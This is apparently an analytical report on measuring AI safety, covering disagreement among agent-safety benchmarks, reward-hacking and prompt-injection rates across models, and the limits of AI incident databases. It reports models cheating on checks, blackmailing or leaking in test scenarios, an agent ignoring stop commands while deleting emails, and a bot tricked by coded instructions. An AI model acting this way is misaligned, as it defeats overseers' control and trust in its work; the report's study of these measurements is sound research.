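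This second result is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and every test that uses a judge model is a refusal test, so grouping the tests by format gives nearly the same groups as grouping them by concept. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark, which ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. Picking the safer of two options and declining a request in one's own words are plausibly different skills, but one benchmark cannot show how general the effect is.

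Desai and colleagues then checked whether particular benchmarks measure what their labels say. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Other researchers had already criticised the easier half of BBQ as a reading test. Bias benchmarks correlate so poorly with one another that one can easily correlate more with reasoning, and the result doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures only reasoning. Still, the result makes BBQ accuracy a weak basis for claims about bias. Of the model releases that Desai and colleagues examined, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came with BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

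In DecodingTrust's fairness test, a model predicts from someone's age, education, race and other details whether they earn more than $50,000, and it scores well if its predictions differ little between groups. A model that knows more about income inequality may predict larger differences and so score as less fair. Scores on the test correlate more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and the correlation with knowledge benchmarks is negative.

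OR-Bench, a safety test that measures over-refusal, did well by this method because it was far closer to other over-refusal tests than to any of the capability groups. Over-refusal is a narrow behaviour with a fairly clear definition, while "bias" covers stereotyped answers, unequal predictions and failures to notice differences that matter. Much of the disagreement among safety tests may come from labels that are too broad.

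### Four tests of AI agents

The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Wang and colleagues compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge has the model read records of what other agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. AgentHarm gives the agent a harmful multi-step task and measures how much of it the agent completes. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to support much of a conclusion, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and 18 models.

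R-Judge's headline score turned out to have a basic flaw. The score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a fraction p of its verdicts are correct, so its precision is p. Its score is therefore

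F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690 on R-Judge, where 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's score also depends heavily on the mix of records. It would be 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were.

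The flaw also affects comparisons between real models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, so it was close to the program that always answers "unsafe". Its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. A buyer who saw only F1 would think the two models were equally good judges. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.52 for Llama, barely better than chance, and 0.76 for o3-mini.

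The choice of score also determines how strongly R-Judge correlates with capability. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the test of school and university knowledge, while the share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16, even though both scores come from the same models' answers. Someone could therefore cite R-Judge for or against the claim that safety scores are really capability scores.

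The three benchmarks with enough models ranked them in very different orders. The table shows six of the 18, with higher scores meaning safer.

| Model | Low completion of harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resistance to hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
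| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect low capability, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. But Mistral Nemo, which did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions, scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm, so low capability alone does not guarantee a good score.

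Noise in the choice of questions does not explain the disagreement either. When Wang and colleagues split each of the three tests into random halves, the halves ranked the models so similarly that the implied reliability of each test was at least 0.96. Each model ran only once, so this check cannot detect variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues set out to extend an earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, which had also found low agreement among four agent-safety benchmarks on 12 models. The newer study shows that a small comparison can also suggest a false pattern. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and the share of harmless records recognised in R-Judge was −0.64, which suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks did so by treating everything as suspicious, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

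Chance could easily have produced the first figure. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what unrelated scores would produce. Even the figure for all 18 models is imprecise, and leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39. The data therefore rule out using one score in place of the other but cannot show that the two behaviours are independent.

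### Comparing scores with other behaviour

A benchmark is more trustworthy if its scores predict behaviour in a different test. Wang and colleagues chose three outcomes: success at customer-service tasks, resistance to jailbreaks, and avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They call the last one misalignment safety. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%.

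Once the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict was removed, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, the largest of the adjusted correlations. AgentHarm's correlation was only 0.13 with misalignment safety and −0.23 with task success. The two tests of harmful compliance thus agreed with each other but were weak guides to other behaviour, as the theory of separate behaviours predicts.

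The evidence for that prediction is still weak. The 95% interval around 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer. Two models could not complete AgentHarm, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero. A study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is at least about 0.62. The study's many small correlations could therefore reflect moderate true correlations that it could not detect.

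The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was no more stable. It was about −0.45 in the original 21 models, which suggested that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail and leak. It shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, for a total of 40, and was +0.07 among the new models alone. All three values are compatible with no correlation. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so it is unclear whether newer models differ or the first sample was unusual.

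Safety scores did differ by developer. Among models with similar general knowledge scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek V3 19%. Across 33 models from seven developers, after adjustment for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in misalignment safety and more than half in jailbreak resistance. Differences in capability could still explain some of this, because knowledge tests do not measure skill at using tools, but it seems more likely that developers train their models differently.

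### Cheating by current models

Both studies mostly concern older models, but differences between today's models are just as large. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks, on 1 December. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the way its work is checked. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

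The test has only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but not for the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Capability might explain part of that spread, because a model that can do a task honestly may be less likely to fake it. The developers with low rates do have very capable agents. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the top performers on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance jobs. But capability could also increase cheating, since a weak model may lack the skill to find a loophole.

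The best evidence against a simple capability explanation comes from comparing closely related models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used four pairs of open models to study the effect of reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length. This training usually makes models more capable, yet it raised the rate at which they exploited badly specified tasks by 32% to 170%. More capable models therefore do not automatically cheat less. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that models often learn to cheat during training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic probably have low rates because they changed the training or the checks.

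Other tests of cheating rank models in a broadly similar order but give very different rates. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases, compared with 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for DeepSeek and Gemini, and 78% for Grok, IT Brew reports. In the specification-gaming study, too, Claude models had the lowest rates and Grok 4 the highest. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ, but Claude models did well and Grok models did badly on all three tests of this fairly narrow behaviour. A model's rate also depends on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on one test and 11% on another because the tests offered different temptations.

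Results on prompt injection complicate the idea that safety consists of separate behaviours. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Google also has a cheating rate of 62.8%, but for a different model, so the contrast does not show that one model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Anthropic's models did well on both tests, and Nvidia's open models did badly on both. A developer that works hard on one safety problem may well work hard on others, which would make otherwise separate behaviours improve together.

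### Why disagreement is not always a fault

Tests of different behaviours should disagree. Wang and colleagues argue that spotting danger in a record and declining a harmful job are different activities, so ranking models differently doesn't invalidate either of their two tests. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful.

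This reply defends the individual tests but does not justify treating any one of them, or a simple average, as a measure of overall safety. An Apgar total is useful because doctors can compare it with what happens to newborns. Nobody has yet made an equivalent comparison for an average of refusal, bias and prompt-injection scores.

Risks add up even when behaviours are unrelated. The expected harm from an AI agent is exposure × failure rate × average damage, summed over every kind of failure. A benchmark at best estimates the failure rate. Suppose agent A cheats 1% of the time and follows 20% of hidden instructions, agent B cheats 10% of the time and follows 2%, and each failure does the same damage.

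| | Daily chances to cheat | Daily hidden instructions | Expected failures, agent A | Expected failures, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 102 |
| Travel agency | 100 | 1,000 | 201 | 30 |

Agent A is safer for the software company, and agent B is safer for the travel agency. A ranking of the agents by average score would be wrong for one of the two companies, however carefully the testers had measured each rate.

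Risk can also rise while the failure rate stays the same, because each failure can do more damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant, because a stronger model's methods could be harder to detect and more harmful when they work.

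To find out whether one overall score is justified, researchers would need to run many models on the same safety tests and compare the results with harm outside the tests. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent models, and more if many come from the same few developers. Wang and colleagues did not use any outcome that measures harm in deployment. A better outcome would be, for example, the number of confirmed unauthorised payments per million tasks, compared across models doing similar work for similar customers.

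If AgentHarm scores predicted help with crime but not unauthorised payments, and prompt-injection scores did the reverse, buyers and regulators would need to consider each score separately. A single safety score would be reasonable if every score predicted every kind of harm about equally well, even after adjusting for capability. Testing this would require data on how many tasks each model had handled and how many harms had gone unnoticed, and public records of AI incidents contain neither number.

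## The view that incident counts mostly reflect deployment and reporting

Public archives of AI incidents are growing fast. The AI Incident Database rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the monthly count from the OECD's automated monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026, and that its six-month average reached 326. Many people who study the archives, including some who run them, think the rise mostly reflects wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists, rather than AI becoming more dangerous.

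The rise has continued. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to the end of January 2026 and 148 from May to July, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular post by one of the database's editors (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November the database had reached entry 1828, which means it had added 210 more in about three and a half months. The monthly pace therefore rose from 36 to 49 to 60 within a year.

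The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier. That increase of nearly 30 entries a day is far above the January peak, but the two figures may not be comparable. The newer total includes "hazards", the OECD's term for events that could lead to harm but have not done so, and the OECD is still reclassifying old entries.

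### How the archives count

The human editors of the AI Incident Database work mainly from news articles, legal allegations and other public documents. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the editors combine reports of the same event into one entry.

What counts as one incident is often unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could log the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The amount of harm behind an entry therefore varies widely. Entry 1824 covers a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while entry 1825 covers a self-driving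 bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

New entries often record old incidents. Of the first 122 entries in the batch for May to July 2026, only about a third have an incident date in those three months. More than 30 are dated 2025, and one is dated 2020. For this reason, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years keep changing. The figure of 362 for 2025 is a snapshot, and the database total for that year is probably higher by now.

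The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor depends on software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into a single event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve no harm or danger, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The software then finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and another model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

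The software attaches articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted more than once. The software can also group articles wrongly on a single day. Two entries dated 1 December 2026 seem to cover the same attack on Canadian government networks, and one combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

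The monitor's categories are also broad. Its recent hazards include a forecast that AI could destroy trillions of dollars of asset value and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Its recent incidents include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas. Its figure of 435 in a month is therefore not a count of accidents. The OECD's subtitle for the monitor accurately describes it as a "media discourse monitor".

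### Three factors behind a count

If each harm produces at most one entry, the number of incidents we should expect to find on record is a product of three factors:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, such as a mile driven or a conversation held, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm is recorded. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same three factors (exposure, harm rate and reporting probability) as the reason raw counts cannot measure risk. They expect that, without much more information about deployment, incident reports will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. This criticism comes partly from within incident reporting, since one of them, Sean McGregor,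 founded the AI Incident Database.

The table shows an invented AI service in a first year and two possible versions of a later year.

| | Uses (exposure) | Harms per million uses | Actual harms | Reporting probability | Expected recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Later year, version A | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Later year, version B | 20 million | 40 | 800 | 2.5% | 20 |

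If a developer halves an AI service's harm rate while use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm, the incident count doubles. If a second service's harm rate and use both double, four times as many people get hurt, but the count can stay flat because the story is no longer new and most cases go unreported. Someone who had only the counts would worry about the first service and ignore the second.

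The database's incident total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, which is too much to be chance. If exposure doubled and the reporting probability stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 22%. If exposure grew by 20% and the reporting probability by 10%, the harm rate rose by 18%. Nobody has measured exposure or reporting probability across all the systems in the database, so the totals are compatible with either a fall or a rise in the harm rate.

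Deployment and reporting affect incident counts in different ways, though critics of the counts tend to mention them together. If people use AI twice as much and the harm rate per use stays the same, twice as many people get hurt. A count that doubles for this reason is a good guide to total harm, and it misleads only readers who take it as evidence that each use has become more dangerous. Risk depends on exposure as well as hazard, so growth in deployment adds to it. A change in the probability that an incident is reported, however, changes the count even when harm stays the same.

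### How a harm gets into the record

For a harm to enter the AI Incident Database, somebody must notice it and connect it to an AI system, a journalist or another public source must report it, and a submitter or editor must find the report. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at each step. If they are 50%, 10% and 40%, 2% of harms reach the database. If editors search harder and raise the last chance to 80%, the count will double even if the number of harms stays the same.

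Many harms are never counted because no one identifies them as AI incidents. Someone rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. Paeth and colleagues point to harms that are spread thinly across a society, where it may be impossible to identify any one person who was hurt. For example, a recommendation algorithm might steer people towards false claims about an election.

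At the second step, the record depends on what journalists find interesting. Daniel Atherton, the editor who writes the roundups, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny and that reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harms people experience. Stanford HAI adds that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

Companies know about many failures that journalists never hear of, but they have a strong reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a careful internal account of how a product hurt somebody is the kind of evidence a plaintiff's lawyer looks for. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which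 McGregor calls "incident analogues", but these rarely become public. The same companies resist governments' efforts to collect incident reports, and the reporting laws passed so far in the European Union and California cover only the most serious cases. Paeth and colleagues note that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because a company may have lost its logs or may not know whether the AI system caused the harm.

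The third step can produce a cluster of incidents simply because an editor went looking for them. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched back through the local press to see what the database had missed. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. But one editor's search of one small country's press turned up about a tenth of the entries for those three months, so similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more incidents.

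One way to correct for media attention is to divide the number of reported incidents by the amount of news about AI. OECD (2026) researchers told a conference in January that reported incidents were rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. The monitor's page now says the share has fallen. This fits the idea that reported incidents are rising because AI is in the news more. But news volume is a poor proxy for exposure. A year with many stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the incident share even if the harm rate had not changed.

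General media attention cannot be the whole explanation either, because different kinds of incident have moved in different directions. Booth reports an analysis that used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries. It found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving people's relationships with chatbots rose. Malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, has grown eightfold since 2022. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it. A general surge of interest in AI would have raised every category. The differences could as easily reflect a change in what journalists find interesting as a change in harm.

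### A test with self-driving cars

Checking how well news-based incident records follow real events requires a second record that does not depend on the news. One such record comes from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month.

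The database has between zero and four incidents a month, while the state's record has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series is only 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in the other. Since news often arrives late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation, at two months, was 0.199, still not statistically significant.

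They then sorted each month into one of six phases that they had adapted from public health, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The phase depends on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

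Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With chance agreement of 9.7%, kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is barely above chance.

The last comparison searched for turning points, months in which the average level of a series shifts. It found five in the state's collision record and three in the database, and only two coincided. The database did not show the shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023.

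News coverage can be a misleading guide to how often accidents happen. In October 2023 a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Yet the database recorded slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, but the database showed no sign of the sharp drop in Cruise's collisions.

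The test has several weaknesses, and most of them make the database look worse than it is. Abraham and colleagues say they compared the records from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they report 85 months, and their percentages fit that number. For example, they say that 54% of months had no incident in the database, which matches 46 months out of 85, but 46 out of 74 would be 62%. Either a date is wrong or the comparison includes 11 extra months. If those months came after the database series had ended and were entered as zeros, they could have weakened the agreement between the records.

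Small numbers also limit how high the correlation could have been. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists report a random 8% of them. The news would then be a fair sample, but it would average less than one incident a month. Chance would cause most of the variation in the news counts, and the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. If the months are independent, the 95% interval around the observed correlation of 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33. The observed correlation is therefore somewhat lower than a fair sample would be expected to produce, but with so few incidents it could never have been close to 1.

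Kappa's maximum is similarly limited, because California had at least one collision in every month, so the 46 months without a news incident could not match. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. Agreement is still poor, but not as poor as the kappa of 0.062 suggests.

The two records also cover such different events that they would not correlate very well even if both were accurate. The state counts every collision involving a test vehicle in California, however minor. The database's self-driving category includes incidents from elsewhere, allegations that Tesla misdescribed its driver-assistance software, and a case about the navigation app Waze and wildfires.

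The study is therefore good evidence against using monthly counts of incidents reported in the news to track the safety of self-driving cars. It is weaker evidence about yearly totals for all kinds of AI, which are larger and less affected by chance.

### Did the cars become safer?

Abraham and colleagues go further and attribute the recorded incidents to growth in deployment rather than increasing risk. They base this on the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024, for which they have mileage data. The database has 39 self-driving incidents in that period, and companies drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month.

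The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The p-value implies a 95% interval for the monthly change of about −0.065 to +0.019 incidents per million miles. Over four years, that ranges from a fall to nearly zero to a rise of about 0.9 per million miles, which is more than half the average rate. The data therefore can't establish whether the rate fell, or support the claim that deployment alone drives the count. The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. Counting only California collisions would make it a much better test.

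It isn't clear whether the count is rising. Over the full period from 2014 to 2025, one of the paper's statistical models shows a significant increase (p = 0.007), but a straight-line trend does not (p = 0.775).

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistics alone cannot extract the harm rate from the database, and they propose that experts read the reports instead. As a demonstration, they used the reports to identify when Waymo first appeared in California and when Cruise arrived and left. However, they assume at the start that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, which implies that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. This may well be true of self-driving cars, but assuming it makes the argument that deployment explains the count circular. The readers also already knew the industry's history, so the exercise does not show that a panel could do the same for an unfamiliar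 technology.

### The missing denominator

Self-driving cars are the easy case because everyone agrees that the opportunities for harm can be measured in miles driven, and those miles are recorded. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of an equivalent measure elsewhere is the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Santoro advised the project that produced the self-driving study, so the two works are not independent, but the argument does not depend on that study. Incident counts can rise because failures are more frequent, use is wider or reporting is better. These causes call for different policies, and regulators cannot tell them apart without a denominator.

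For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, the right denominator is unclear. It could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage. For hiring software, the right denominator is more clearly the number of individual decisions the software influences. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody has a count of the decisions, and employers do not have to disclose it.

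Medicine has the opposite problem, because several denominators are plausible. Santoro describes three: all outputs of an AI system, all decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and all patient encounters in which an AI system is active. If 12 patients at a hospital come to harm in a year after care that involved AI, the hospital's incident rate depends on which denominator it uses.

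| Denominator | Number in the year | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 1.2 per thousand |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 0.3 per thousand |
| AI outputs | 2 million | 0.006 per thousand |

The choice of denominator affects trends as well as levels. If the hospital sets its software to update every patient's risk score twice as often, the number of outputs doubles and the harm rate per output halves, even though the patients' care has not changed. A vendor who could choose the denominator could report a steadily falling harm rate just by increasing the number of outputs.

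An overall rate can also hide who gets hurt. If one group of patients accounts for 10% of encounters and is harmed three times per thousand encounters, while all other patients are harmed once per thousand, the overall rate is 1.2 per thousand. Santoro therefore wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status. Santoro also points out that even a well-measured rate does not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a comparison with similar patients treated without AI.

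Dividing recorded incidents by exposure corrects for deployment but not for reporting, because the result is the harm rate multiplied by the probability that a harm is reported. If journalists lose interest in self-driving cars, the number of incidents in the news per mile driven will fall even if the cars are no safer. California's figures are useful because the state has a count of miles driven and the law requires collisions to be reported, which should keep the reporting probability high and steady. A hospital regulator who counted every AI-assisted decision but learned about injuries from newspapers would still not know the harm rate.

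### What an incomplete count can establish

There is a strong case against using incident counts to claim that AI is becoming more or less dangerous per use. Incident archives may still tell us something about danger, because some conclusions don't require knowing the rate of incidents per use.

One confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen. The entries from May to July 2026 include an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, and a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in digital tokens after a user sent instructions in Morse code. A company about to give an agent access to its email or money can learn from these entries what to test for, even though they don't show how often agents ignore commands or are tricked by coded messages.

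A count of genuine, distinct harms also sets a lower bound on how many occurred, since the reporting probability cannot exceed 1. If the exposure is known, the count gives a minimum harm rate as well. With 30 confirmed injuries in 10 million uses, there were at least three injuries per million uses. Setting a maximum requires some knowledge of reporting. If at least 5% of injuries are recorded, there were at most about 60 per million uses.

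The lower bound holds only for entries that describe real harm. Many entries in the AI Incident Database are allegations or near misses, so someone would have to check them before counting them. The OECD's total of 19,533 is not a lower bound on anything, because it includes forecasts, warnings and probable duplicates.

How far one can trust a trend depends on what share of cases the database recorded at the start. Recorded malicious use of AI has grown eightfold since 2022. If the real number of cases had not changed, the share recorded would have had to grow eightfold, which is possible only if the database recorded at most one case in eight in 2022. This is very likely for scams, because most victims never speak to a journalist, so better reporting could account for much of the increase. But nearly all deaths caused by driverless taxis would make the news, so an eightfold increase in recorded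 deaths would mean many more people had died.

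## The view that imperfect indicators can still show changes in risk

Capability and deployment are both parts of risk, although this report's question treats them as separate from it. A model's capability limits how dangerous its outputs can be, so it is part of the hazard, and the number of people using the model is part of the exposure. Someone who learns that a chatbot for questions about medicines now holds four times as many conversations has therefore learned something about the risk. It would be a mistake, however, to treat any one factor as the whole risk.

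A developer who knows only how much use has grown can still work out how much safer each conversation needs to become to keep total injuries flat. If use grows fourfold, injuries per conversation must fall to a quarter of their former level.

People who defend imperfect indicators argue that an analyst can often measure the factors an indicator leaves out, or at least put bounds on how much they could have changed, and so learn whether risk is rising or falling.

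### What a failed capability test can rule out

Capability tests give their strongest evidence about risk when a model fails them. If an attack requires a step that the model cannot perform, the model cannot carry out the attack, however it tends to behave and however many people use it. AI developers have used this argument to justify releasing models. For instance, if a model does badly on tasks involved in making a biological weapon, the developer may conclude that it does not yet need special safeguards against that use.

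Doing well on the same tasks does not show that a model will cause harm, because the model may refuse to help or the attacker may fail at something else. Failure can rule out harm only if an attacker cannot skip the failed step or get it done elsewhere, and the test is no harder than the real task. The testers must also have tried hard to get the model's best performance, with tools, repeated attempts and perhaps extra training. Even then, the result would not rule out harm if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose.

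A model can also fail every attempt by chance. If it fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% interval), which is 1% after 300 failures. At that rate, a thousand attackers making ten attempts each could expect about 100 successes in total. The argument is therefore much stronger when the model also fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one.

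It also stops applying as models improve, and it no longer applies to hacking. @IT's *タイムズ、デジタル庁、不正アクセス続出の“魔の9月” 一連の背景にはAIの悪用？* (2026) describes an intrusion in which attackers used AI agents to do in under ten hours what would have taken human operators about two weeks. In another case, security researchers used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to find a flaw in software behind OpenAI's support forum and Opus 5 to turn it into a working attack. Developers of models that can do this have to rely on refusals, monitoring and limits on access, so they need to know how often those safeguards fail.

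### Weighting test scores by what people ask

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Cheng Yu and colleagues, found that 166 (79%) use pass or fail rates as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a typical benchmark, a model that writes five crude jokes loses as many points as one that explains how to make five poisons.

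Yu and colleagues propose a correction for how often each kind of request occurs:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. The figure comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The result is an estimate of the share of all requests that belong to the category and get an answer instead of a refusal. The example model is Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024.

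Two of the four results in the paper's main table do not follow from the formula. The table gives 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the refusal rates and prevalences in the same table produce about 0.0015 and 0.0090. The appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, and the arithmetic works there, so the main table probably has them swapped.

| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate in main table | Printed result | Result from the formula | Result with the appendix's refusal rates |
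|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The printed table makes answered requests for violent content look about ten times as common as those for sexual content, but in either corrected version, those for sexual content are six to ten times as common. The error doesn't change the paper's main point, because refusal rates between 0.8 and 1 still correspond to frequencies that differ by a factor of several hundred.

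Yu and colleagues say that their correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within each category, but the ranking can change when the categories are added up. In their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused a larger share of requests than Meta's small Llama 3 8B on self-harm, hate and violence, and a larger share overall (84.4% against 70.9%). But it refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content, by far the most common category, while Llama refused 80.2%. Opus would therefore answer about 20 requests from the four categories in every 1,000 requests of all kinds it received, and Llama about 14.

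The formula leaves out severity, which determines whether Opus is actually the riskier model. If the other categories are weighted equally, Opus is safer only if a bad answer about self-harm does more than about 160 times as much damage as an explicit story. Another problem is that the formula combines refusal rates on prompts written to be harmful with the prevalence of all user requests in a category, some of which are probably mild.

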